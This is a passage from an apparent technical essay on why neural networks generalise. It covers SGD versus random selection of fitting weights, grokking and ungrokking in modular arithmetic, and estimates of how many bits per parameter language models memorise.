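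The same arithmetic makes a complicated target unlikely to be picked. A typical function from the full list has a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁰, so wrong functions would still vastly outnumber it after 100 examples. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on different targets, its error on new inputs rose with the target's complexity, and it did not generalise well on random functions.

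They also derived a guarantee from an existing theorem. Let P be the chance that a random network gets all m training labels right, and let ε be the average error on new data of the random networks that do. With 95% confidence,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(40m)]/(m − 1)

Suppose there are two classes and 10,000 training examples. If a random network fits the labels no more often than coin flips would, P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound guarantees an error of at most about 50%, which is no better than guessing. If P is 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is still tiny, the guaranteed maximum falls to 13%. Because P depends on the labels, this bound, unlike Rademacher complexity, can differ between true and random labels on the same images. With an approximation for P, the bounds correlated well with the true error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

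The guarantee holds for a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data. To apply it to ordinary training, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the fitting weights almost uniformly.

### Does SGD choose like a random draw?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They estimated the chance that training with SGD to zero error produces a given function, and compared it with that function's share among random networks that fit the same training data. The two probabilities correlated well for standard architectures and datasets, and the same tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. They concluded that SGD is not the primary source of the preference for simple functions, although it can cause smaller departures from a random draw.

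However, when probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, the correlation could remain high even if SGD favoured some functions ten times as strongly as a random draw does. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also object that the approximation behind the result requires infinitely wide networks.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the architecture's bias toward simple functions. They used networks that pass from an ordered regime to a chaotic one as the random weights get larger. Each layer makes similar inputs more alike in the ordered regime and less alike in the chaotic one. Small changes in the input can therefore flip a chaotic network's output, and its bias toward simple functions is weaker. On Boolean functions, the researchers accurately predicted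 what SGD would find by combining this bias with an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data.

So only some neural networks have this preference. *Neural Redshift* (2024), a study of untrained networks by Teney and colleagues, traces it to components such as ReLU neurons. A sine neuron with a weight of 3 computes sin(3x), which completes less than half a wave for inputs between 0 and 1. Raising the weight to 30 makes it complete almost five waves. The same change to a ReLU neuron only makes its slope steeper, and the function still has one bend in the same place. Random networks of sine neurons with large weights would therefore favour much more complicated functions.

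### Guess and check

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues trained an image classifier with 13 methods, two of which did not use gradients. The classifier generalised far better than a linear model with every method. But all 13 methods search for a solution, and the search itself could bias which solutions they find.

In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found networks that fit the training data without using gradient descent. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network fitted every training example, a procedure they call guess and check. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, with 2 to 32 training images in total.

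Bad solutions did exist, since the same LeNet could fit the training images perfectly while misclassifying 10,000 test images. Yet the randomly drawn networks did much better than linear models, and Chiang and colleagues reported that the networks' test accuracy was very similar to that of networks trained with SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well take up far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that don't. Earlier work by Huang's group was consistent with this. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) recounts that when the training data included extra examples with wrong labels, training ended at minima with much smaller volumes.

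Chiang and colleagues state a large qualification to the similarity with SGD, which is that they compared only networks with about the same training loss, measured after rescaling the weights. Without this restriction, SGD would have done much better, because most of the randomly drawn networks had a high loss even though they classified every training image correctly. The restriction removes one of SGD's main effects, which is to keep lowering the loss after the network has the right answers.

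Guess and check is also impractically slow on larger training sets. Coin flips match 16 labels about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion. For somewhat larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used methods such as pattern search, which changes one weight at a time without using gradients. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but the researchers note that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, because such methods do not draw weights uniformly.

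### A fairer test of SGD

Peleg and Hein found that the starting weights had lowered SGD's test accuracy. They trained 2,000 LeNets with SGD on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. They also used guess and check, drawing random LeNets until they had 2,000 that fitted the same images. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiment, its test accuracy averaged 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. When it started from weights of a standard size for such networks, its average rose to 96.3%.

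This change does not help guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network without biases by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant and leaves the predicted class unchanged. It does affect SGD. Weights between −1 and 1 are on average five times as large as weights between −0.2 and 0.2, so with five layers the outputs are 5⁵ = 3,125 times as large. A margin of 0.001 with the smaller weights becomes about 3 with the larger ones, and the slope of the logistic loss falls from 0.5 to 0.04. Once the network with larger weights classifies the training images correctly, its gradients are so small that SGD almost stops, and the images stay close to the boundary.

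In another experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from randomly drawn networks that already fitted the training data. SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case, to about the level it reached from ordinary random weights. SGD therefore kept favoring networks that generalize better even after the training data was fitted. The experiment also shows that the best solutions are only a small part of the set of networks that fit the data, since random draws rarely find them.

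This weakens the volume hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Random networks that fitted 16 images still classified 82.8% of new ones correctly without gradient descent, though partly because 0s and 7s are easy to tell apart.

### Wider networks and deeper ones

If larger networks generalise better, the cause could be either the architecture's preference or the optimiser. Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks did better under guess and check, again at similar training loss. Peleg and Hein show that this conclusion depends on how the loss is rescaled. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of its weight norms, which is hard to compare between networks of different widths. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of the steepest slope of the output, wider random networks did worse at the same loss.

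They therefore relied mainly on plain test accuracy, which needs no rescaling, and repeated the comparison with an MLP and a small ResNet.

| Change to the network | Random networks that fit | Networks trained with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons per layer | Accuracy mostly unchanged | Accuracy rises |
| More layers | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls or stays the same |

Increasing width also didn't change the chance that a random network fits the training data, while increasing depth lowered it. The benefit of width thus came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. The harm from depth seems to come mostly from the architecture, since the harm appeared even without SGD. Peleg and Hein warn that these results concern very small training sets, with at most 32 MNIST or 24 CIFAR-10 images, and that deep networks can generalise very well with more data.

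Even the narrowest network had enough capacity to represent a better solution than the one SGD found with a few dozen training images. When the researchers trained it on 400 images, it fitted them all and did much better on new ones.

In some models, random selection gets worse as width grows. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves this for matrix factorisation. The earlier table, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and an unknown x in the bottom row, can be written as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁. If the inner width is one, the product has rank one, so every random draw that fits the known entries has x = 6. If the inner width is very large, each entry is a sum of many random products, and the four entries become almost independent. The known entries then give almost no information about x, and its values in the random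 draws are scattered around zero. Gradient descent from a very small start would approach 6 whatever the width.

In image classification, unlike in this table, even a very wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the label of one image still helps predict the labels of others. This may be why Peleg and Hein found no loss of accuracy as networks got wider.

### How a small solution fills a large space

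Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that a deep ReLU network picked at random from those that fit the training data can generalise if a much smaller network could compute the true function. Their proof relies on the number of ways to embed the small network in the large one.

Suppose each layer has 1,000 neurons, and the small network needs only 10 of them. Two neighbouring layers have a million connections between them. Only the 10,000 that lead into the 10 useful neurons need particular values, and those that come from spare neurons must be close to zero. The other 990,000 can take any value because they lead into spare neurons, whose outputs have almost no effect on the useful ones. The small network therefore accounts for a far larger share of the weight settings than a function that needs particular values for all million connections.

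Madhow and Wang show that if the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, the error on new data is at most about

wdWD/n

where n is the number of training examples, and constants and logarithms are left out. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the top of this fraction is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. The bound thus depends on the smallest network that explains the data, even though the random draw takes no account of size.

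This closely matches the selection picture. The spare weights are still there, with values that do not disturb the output, and nothing has pushed them towards zero.

But the bound grows in proportion to the width. If we widen the network without adding data, the bound eventually guarantees nothing, so it doesn't rule out the decline that Alexander and colleagues proved for matrix factorisation. Madhow and Wang extend their theorem to training sets in which an adversary has changed some of the labels, which the random networks must also fit. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong, the error is at most about Wq, again without constants and logarithms, as long as the depth grows suitably with the amount of data. For a width of 100 and 0.1% wrong labels, that is 10%, but for a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Wide networks trained in practice often cope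 with far more noise than that.

### The training procedure decides the rest

Researchers can't use guess and check with a realistic training set, but they can test whether the training procedure changes the result when the architecture's preference stays the same. The ResNet-9 experiments of Das and colleagues come close to such a test. Their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sums to a standard size, so multiplying a layer's starting weights by a constant has almost no effect on the predicted classes. A random draw should therefore produce nearly the same functions, with nearly the same probabilities, at every weight scale. Yet SGD with a low learning rate generalised far worse from large starting weights than from small ones.

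Das and colleagues found that other optimisers removed most of this difference. One of them, Adam, adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. With the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, the gap between the best and worst starting scales was 26.5 points for SGD, 4.3 for Adam and 4.0 for Muon.

Das and colleagues suggest using the total regularisation a network has received, rather than the number of passes, to measure how fast the effect of its starting point fades. For weight decay, the total is the decay strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates. In one set of SGD runs, a total of 0.94 still left a gap of 17.4 points, while a total of 4.7 brought it below one point. For plain SGD, the total depends on the squared learning rate divided by the batch size. At the low learning rate, it had reached only about 0.01 after 5,000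 passes, which explains why longer training did not help. The formulas come from simple linear models, so Das and colleagues treat them as a guide to the experiments, not a theorem about ResNets.

Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity preference that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the architecture's random functions. Their results with the standard recipe partly support this, since it removed the gap and gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%. But the architecture's preference could still affect the result of training even when the starting scale does not. A uniform draw from the fitting weights doesn't depend on a starting point, so making training less dependent on its start could bring it closer to a random draw. Das and colleagues varied only the scale of the weights, and did not measure how often random networks compute the functions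 that training found.

The most direct estimate of the two contributions still comes from the 16 images of 0s and 7s. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, random networks that fit reached 82.8%, and SGD from a good initialisation reached 96.3%. The architecture and the training data therefore account for about 33 of the 46 points above guessing, and SGD for the other 13 or so. SGD looks more important when measured by errors, because it removed almost four-fifths of those that random selection left. Mingard, Rees and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to improve networks that already do. On this evidence, the architecture explains much of why they generalise at all, and the training procedure accounts for much of the further improvement.

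The proportions could be quite different with 50,000 images. More examples rule out more of the wrong functions, so random selection should improve too. Nobody knows how much of SGD's advantage would remain.

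## Grokking: a memorised solution replaced by a general one

When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random networks that already fitted the training data, the networks still got better at classifying new images. On some tasks, the improvement after fitting the training data is far larger. The network fits every training example early, does little better than guessing on new examples for a long time, and then learns to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this grokking. In some of these runs, training visibly removes something the network had learned, so they are the best place to look for shrinking.

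### A million steps

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around when they reach a fixed value called the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network could learn about the numbers, including their order and size, only from the equations.

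In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted the training equations within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose in the first 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million.

Smaller training sets made the delay much longer. When the training set was 25% to 30% of a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the median time five to eight times longer. The network failed to generalise on some tables. For example, it only memorised its training equations for x³ + xy² + y, even with 95% of the table.

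Weight decay helped more than any other change to the training procedure, and training with it required less than half as much data as training with most of the others. Power and colleagues left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network computes after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. From its weights and activations, they found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

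1. It turns the inputs a and b into angles wa and wb, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine. Here w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is called the frequency.
2. It combines the two angles with identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). For the right answer, a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1.
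4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores, giving some frequencies more weight than others.

Addition on a 12-hour clock shows why one frequency isn't enough. For 9 + 5, the right answer is 2. With frequency 1, that answer scores 1, but the wrong answer 3 scores 0.87. With frequency 5, the right answer still scores 1, and 3 scores −0.87. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the right answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1. The margin from a single frequency is much smaller with a modulus of 113, where the best wrong answer scores 0.998.

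The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these from its outputs, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except these five, the loss fell by 70%. The five frequencies are therefore features that the network used, and the remnants of its other computations were slightly harmful.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

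Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues looked for them throughout the training run using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its outputs keep only the five frequencies, so it falls as the general solution develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those frequencies are removed from the outputs. A memorised solution is spread over many frequencies, so removing five would barely affect it, and excluded loss stays low as long as the network can rely on memorised answers.

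| Phase | Epochs (passes through the data) | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one computation. In the second phase, the circuit for the general solution grows while training and test loss stay flat. Excluded loss rises, which shows that the network depends less and less on memorised answers. The replacement therefore begins thousands of epochs before accuracy on new pairs improves.

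During cleanup, weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. This remnant produced wrong outputs on new pairs that interfered with the general circuit's correct ones, so removing it lowers the test loss. The sum of the squared weights falls gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. By this measure the solution gets simpler late in training, as the shrinking picture predicts.

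This is the clearest observed case of training removing something a network had learned. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reports the same three phases in networks that learned group operations other than modular addition. All of these networks are small and were trained on tasks with an exact rule, and the measures work only because researchers already know what the final circuit looks like.

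### Why weight decay removes the memorised solution

Both solutions fit the training data, so the training loss doesn't obviously favour either one. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that weight decay favours the solution that needs smaller weights to produce the same output, which they call the more efficient circuit.

Suppose a memorising circuit needs squared weights that sum to 100 to produce a given output on the training examples, and a general circuit needs only 25. The network can also split the output between the two circuits, in which case the total of the squared weights depends on how output grows with the weights.

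Doubling every weight in a circuit quadruples the sum of its squared weights. If the circuit has two layers, its output also quadruples, so the sum is proportional to the circuit's share of the output. If the circuit has one layer, its output only doubles, so the sum grows with the square of that share.

| Memorising circuit's share of the output | Total cost with two layers | Total cost with one layer |
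|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 31.25 |
| 20% | 40 | **20** |
| 0% | **25** | 25 |

With two layers, moving any output from the memorising circuit to the general one reduces the weight penalty, so weight decay drives the memorising circuit to zero. With one layer, the memorising circuit keeps 20% of the output, because a small contribution from it adds almost nothing to the penalty. Varma and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In a simulation with the same four-to-one ratio of weight penalties, they let output grow with the weights to the power of 1.2, which is between the one-layer and two-layer cases. By their theorem, the memorising circuit then keeps about 11%.

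Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but the delay also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly. In the simulation, each circuit's strength was the product of two weights, as in the smallest two-layer linear network, so a circuit that started with smaller weights grew more slowly. When the general circuit started with smaller weights, the test loss fell long after the training loss. When both circuits started with equal weights, the two losses fell together. When the general circuit was less efficient than the memorising one, it never grew.

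The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but its circuits are fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths. A real network has to build its circuits during training, and Varma and colleagues leave open why general circuits develop more slowly.

### Going back to memorisation

A memorising circuit has to store something for every new training example, so the resources it needs should grow with the training set. The resources a general circuit needs shouldn't change. If the memorising circuit in the example above needs resources in proportion to the number of examples, the two circuits need the same amount with a quarter of the data, and the memorising circuit needs less than the general one below that.

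Varma and colleagues first tested the memorised and general solutions separately, on addition modulo 113, to see how large the weights had to be for each. They trained some networks on random labels so that those networks could only memorise. To produce equally strong outputs, these networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while networks that used the general solution did not.

The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they got every answer right, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to almost zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, an effect they call ungrokking. As the theory predicts, the size at which this happened hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, which affects how strongly training favours the more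 efficient circuit but not which circuit is more efficient. They also found ungrokking on many other modular and group operations.

Networks often forget old skills when they learn new ones, but this network lost the rule while training only on equations from the table it had already learned. All of those equations were consistent with the rule. Weight decay replaced the rule with several hundred memorised answers because storing them needed smaller weights.

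Ungrokking is strong evidence that cleanup doesn't remove the capacity to memorise. Cleanup removed the memorised answers, but further training produced a new memorised solution once the data favoured one. In the selection picture, weight decay favours whichever solution fits the current data with smaller weights, so the favoured solution can change back when the data changes. The experiment is only a partial test of trainability, because it doesn't show how quickly a grokked network could learn arbitrary new labels compared with a fresh one.

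Near the training set size where memorising and generalising are equally efficient, a network could, under the theory, end up with a mixture of the two. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures by training 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, which they call semi-grokking, and one of their examples settled at 83% test accuracy. Other networks stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised completely.

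Which circuits training finds depends on the starting weights as well as on the circuits' efficiency. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, but networks that had already learned the rule ended at about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

A network can also keep memorised answers alongside a general rule when the training data require them. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Doshi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on arithmetic data with some corrupted labels and found that memorisation and generalisation can coexist. Pruning the relevant neurons or adding regularisation reduced the memorisation. This resembles the rules-and-facts model, in which the same network learned a rule and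 stored its exceptions.

### Grokking without weight decay

The circuit-efficiency explanation depends on weight decay, but the original million-step run used none. Nanda and colleagues report that their own networks did not grok without some form of regularisation. Power and colleagues trained on small batches, while Nanda and colleagues used the full training set at every step. Noise from small batches can shrink surplus weights, as Beneventano and colleagues showed in linear networks, so it may have partly substituted for weight decay. Nobody has shown that this explains the different results.

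A stronger counterexample has neither noise nor weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent on the full training set. The network grokked while the overall size of its weights rose, so a pull towards smaller weights can't explain the grokking.

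One proposed explanation of grokking is that the network first fits the training data as well as it can with the features it started with, and only later changes the features themselves. The first phase is called lazy training, or the kernel regime, and the second is called rich training. If the starting features suit the task badly, the solution from lazy training fails on new examples, but the one from rich training can succeed.

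They studied this in a simpler problem, where the target is the square of one weighted sum of D inputs. Each neuron's response is a straight line plus a slight curve of strength ε, so the starting features capture linear functions easily and squares poorly. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the network initially learns squares about 100 times more slowly than linear functions.

A lazy network would need roughly D²/(2ε) examples, or 10,000 here, to learn the target. A network that learns features needs a number that grows only in proportion to D. When the training set is between those two sizes, the network first fits the data partly with a linear function, which makes its test error rise. Then its neurons turn towards the relevant direction, the linear part shrinks, and the test error falls. So training can remove a bad early solution without any penalty on the weights.

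To test the idea, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights can fit the data, so the features hardly change and the delay gets longer. With a small constant, the features have to change early. Reducing the constant without changing the size of the starting weights eliminated grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied and in a network trained on MNIST.

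The MNIST network came from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which reported producing grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminating it on arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attributed grokking to the size of the weights, and had caused the delay on MNIST by starting with unusually large ones. Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that large starting weights cause grokking by making training lazy, and that other ways of making it lazy have the same effect.

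Theorists have since proved that grokking occurs in several simplified settings. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied networks with large starting weights and a little weight decay. Early in training, gradient descent is biased towards solutions that overfit, and a later bias corrects this. They note that the later bias can also come from the gradual approach to a maximum margin or from a preference for flatter minima, though the change may then be less sudden. The two-weight example showed how slowly gradient descent approaches the maximum margin, so a long delay without weight decay is plausible.

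*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes two similar phases, in which training quickly fits the data with the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one. The linear model with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 can also behave like this, because it fits its training example long before weight decay removes the part of its starting weights that the example doesn't constrain. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression, so grokking doesn't require features to change.

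These results don't refute circuit efficiency where weight decay is present, since that theory correctly predicted ungrokking. Varma and colleagues accept that the theory is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent's implicit regularisation adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why grokking usually takes longer with less decay. But this explanation can't cover every case if efficiency means small weights, because the general solution in Kumar's experiment had larger weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

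A general solution can replace a memorised one for more than one reason. Weight decay makes the removal of the memorised solution more complete and usually faster, but delayed generalisation alone does not show that a penalty removed anything.

### Room to memorise, but no time

If a network memorises first because it has spare capacity, grokking should begin at the smallest model size that can memorise the training data. Song and Ye (2026) tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* by training two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of each modular division table.

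They first measured effective capacity, in bits, with random labels. A network has stored all the bits needed to specify a label if it predicts that label perfectly, and none if it guesses evenly among all labels. The most their transformers could store grew by about 0.785 bits per additional parameter (a weight or other trainable number). This figure applies to these small models and this training procedure, not to language models in general.

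For a modulus of 113, the training set has 6,328 equations. Each answer takes about 6.85 bits to specify if it is treated as random, so memorising them all takes about 43,300 bits, or about 55,000 parameters. Models somewhat larger than this had room to store every answer, but they generalised without delay instead of memorising first.

Song and Ye explain this by comparing the time a model takes to memorise with the time it takes to generalise. They measure the first as the number of epochs needed to fit random labels that carry as much information as the real training set, and the second as the number needed to reach 99% accuracy on held-out equations. Both times fall as models get larger, but at first the time to memorise falls faster. Small models therefore generalise before they can memorise, while larger ones memorise first and then grok.

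The time to memorise depended mainly on how much of the model's capacity the labels would fill. If f is that fraction, the time was about

12.1 × e^(11.1f)

epochs. A model needed about 37 epochs when the labels filled a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 when they filled half. This formula summarises the measurements, and Song and Ye don't claim to have derived it from the way the networks learn.

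Across ten moduli between 97 and 139, the model size at which the two times were equal predicted almost perfectly which tasks needed larger models for grokking to begin. However, grokking typically began at a size 32% smaller than predicted. For a modulus of 113, Song and Ye's fitted formulas give equal times at roughly 240,000 parameters. Reducing that by 32% suggests that grokking would begin at around 165,000 parameters, about three times the size needed to store the training set.

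The formulas also predict that for a modulus above about 168, no model size will grok in every run, because memorising the larger table takes too long. This was roughly right. At 193, 197 and 199, no tested model size grokked in all ten runs, but there were five exceptions at moduli between the predicted limit and 193.

The comparison has some weaknesses. A network may also memorise while it learns the real task, which would affect the measured time to generalise. The size of the error in the predictions changed with the training settings, and the experiments on deeper models and different starting weights were inconclusive.

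Even so, the smaller models are evidence against the worry that spare capacity leads to memorisation. They learned the rule first, although they had enough effective capacity to memorise the whole training set, so training didn't have to reduce that capacity to make them generalise.

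## How much a language model's weights store

Song and Ye's arithmetic transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the same quantity in models built like GPT-2 and found about 3.6 bits. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. Its weights take up 3 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the memorised data would be less than a quarter of their size.

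### Counting bits with random strings

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use those probabilities to encode a token with probability p in about −log₂ p bits. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits we need to encode it using the model.

Morris and colleagues made strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a list of 2,048. Without a model, it takes 11 bits to encode each token and 704 to encode each string. No string helps to predict another, so a model can only shorten a string's encoding if its weights contain information about that string. If encoding a string takes 204 bits with the model, the model has stored 500 bits of it. Adding up these savings over the whole dataset gives the total amount stored.

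Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps each, on datasets of many sizes. The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of bits stored rose to a ceiling and stayed there. One model with 6.86 million parameters had a ceiling of about 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 complete strings of 704 bits each. If trained on 100,000 strings, a model at that ceiling would store an average of about 250 bits per string.

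The maximum amount a model could store was roughly proportional to its number of parameters. With 16-bit weights, this maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, with a range of 2.9 to 3.9 across models. With 32-bit weights, the average was 3.83, so doubling the size of each weight increased storage by only 9%.

These figures describe effective capacity because they depend on which solutions training can find. Morris and colleagues treat them as lower bounds, since gradient descent may miss better ones. On the two largest datasets, the total stored was still below the ceiling when training stopped.

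The figure for 1.5 billion parameters is an extrapolation from models at most a seventy-fifth as large, but it has some indirect support. Morris and colleagues used their capacity estimates to predict how well one could tell a model's training passages from unseen ones by comparing losses. To test these predictions, they trained six models with 124 million or 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect identification scores 100, the predictions were off by 0.4 to 9.3 points, with the largest error for one of the smaller models.

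### Memorising real text

A model can predict real text well because it has memorised that text or because it has learned how language works. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. If encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the smaller model, they count 50 bits as memorised. If it takes 250 with the smaller model, they count none.

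In experiments on short web passages with duplicates removed, models trained on larger datasets memorised more in total until they reached their capacity. On datasets larger than that, they memorised less and predicted new text better. Test loss was highest when the dataset contained about as much information as the model could store, a form of double descent. One possible explanation is that a model without enough room to store each passage separately has to reuse information across passages, and that this reuse makes it generalise.

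Morris and colleagues call this change grokking, but it differs from the grokking in modular arithmetic. Each of their measurements comes from a separate model trained on its own dataset, so the results don't show a single model discarding memorised text as it trains. Some of Song and Ye's transformers learned the rule first even though they could have stored every answer, so models can generalise before they run out of capacity.

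Measured memorisation could have fallen even if capacity stayed the same. The measure counts information only where the smaller model predicts the data better than the reference model does, which happens less often as the dataset grows. The weights could contain just as much information as before, with more of it about general patterns that the reference model has also learned.

Models memorised some passages even when they were trained on more text than they could store. In one model with 20 million parameters, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which were rare in the mostly English dataset. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage from a single token.

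Large language models are trained on far more text than they could store. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per training token.

### Why facts give a lower figure

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They trained models on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen details such as birth date, university and employer. These details contain 47.6 bits per person, and in a dataset of a million people each name adds about 7.3 bits, for a total of about 55 million bits. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 27 million parameters to hold them.

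| | Random strings | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as stored | Every token | Names and personal details only |
| Times the model sees each item | About 57,000, for a dataset that just fills the 6.86-million-parameter model | 1,000 |
| Largest model tested | 20 million parameters | About 500 million parameters |
| Bits per parameter | About 3.6 | About 2 |

One reason for the difference is that a model trained on biographies also has to learn their wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li don't count that information. When they gave each person one fixed biography instead of varying the wording, the models stored slightly fewer facts. They attribute this to the models using some capacity to memorise sentence structure.

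Repetition may also contribute. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li consider 1,000 repetitions enough to reach the maximum, but the models trained on random strings had far more repetitions.

Facts may also need to be stored in a more flexible form than random strings. After fine-tuning (further training, here on questions and answers), the models could answer questions such as when a person was born, whereas reproducing a random string only requires continuing it in the original order.

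*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The range is a reasonable rough guide, but the estimates measure different things, so the higher one doesn't show that the lower one was wrong. Training the same models for the same length of time on both kinds of data would show how much of the gap comes from the data.

### Does longer training leave less room?

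Training longer on a fixed set of facts fills more of a model's capacity. Repeating each fact 1,000 times instead of 100 doubled the amount stored. It is harder to tell how much capacity remains after training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, because nobody knows exactly how much information the text contains.

Rounding a model's weights might give a clue to how much information they store. Engineers often round each 16-bit weight to 8, 4 or even 3 bits after training, which is called quantisation and makes the model cheaper to run. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If longer training packs more information into the weights, rounding them should damage the model more.

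Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found this pattern. Their main experiments used models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. The increase in loss from rounding was approximately

C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits left in each weight, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the results. The constants a and b were similar, so the damage depended mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. Each bit removed from the weights multiplied the damage by the same factor.

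For a small enough model, extra training eventually made the version with rounded weights worse, even though the original kept improving. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models may compress more information into their weights as they see more data, so that changing the weights would do more harm. They offer this as an intuition and did not measure how much information the weights contained.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that the learning rate explains much of the pattern. Developers usually reduce the learning rate before training ends. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from rounding rose early in training, then stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. The damage rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall.

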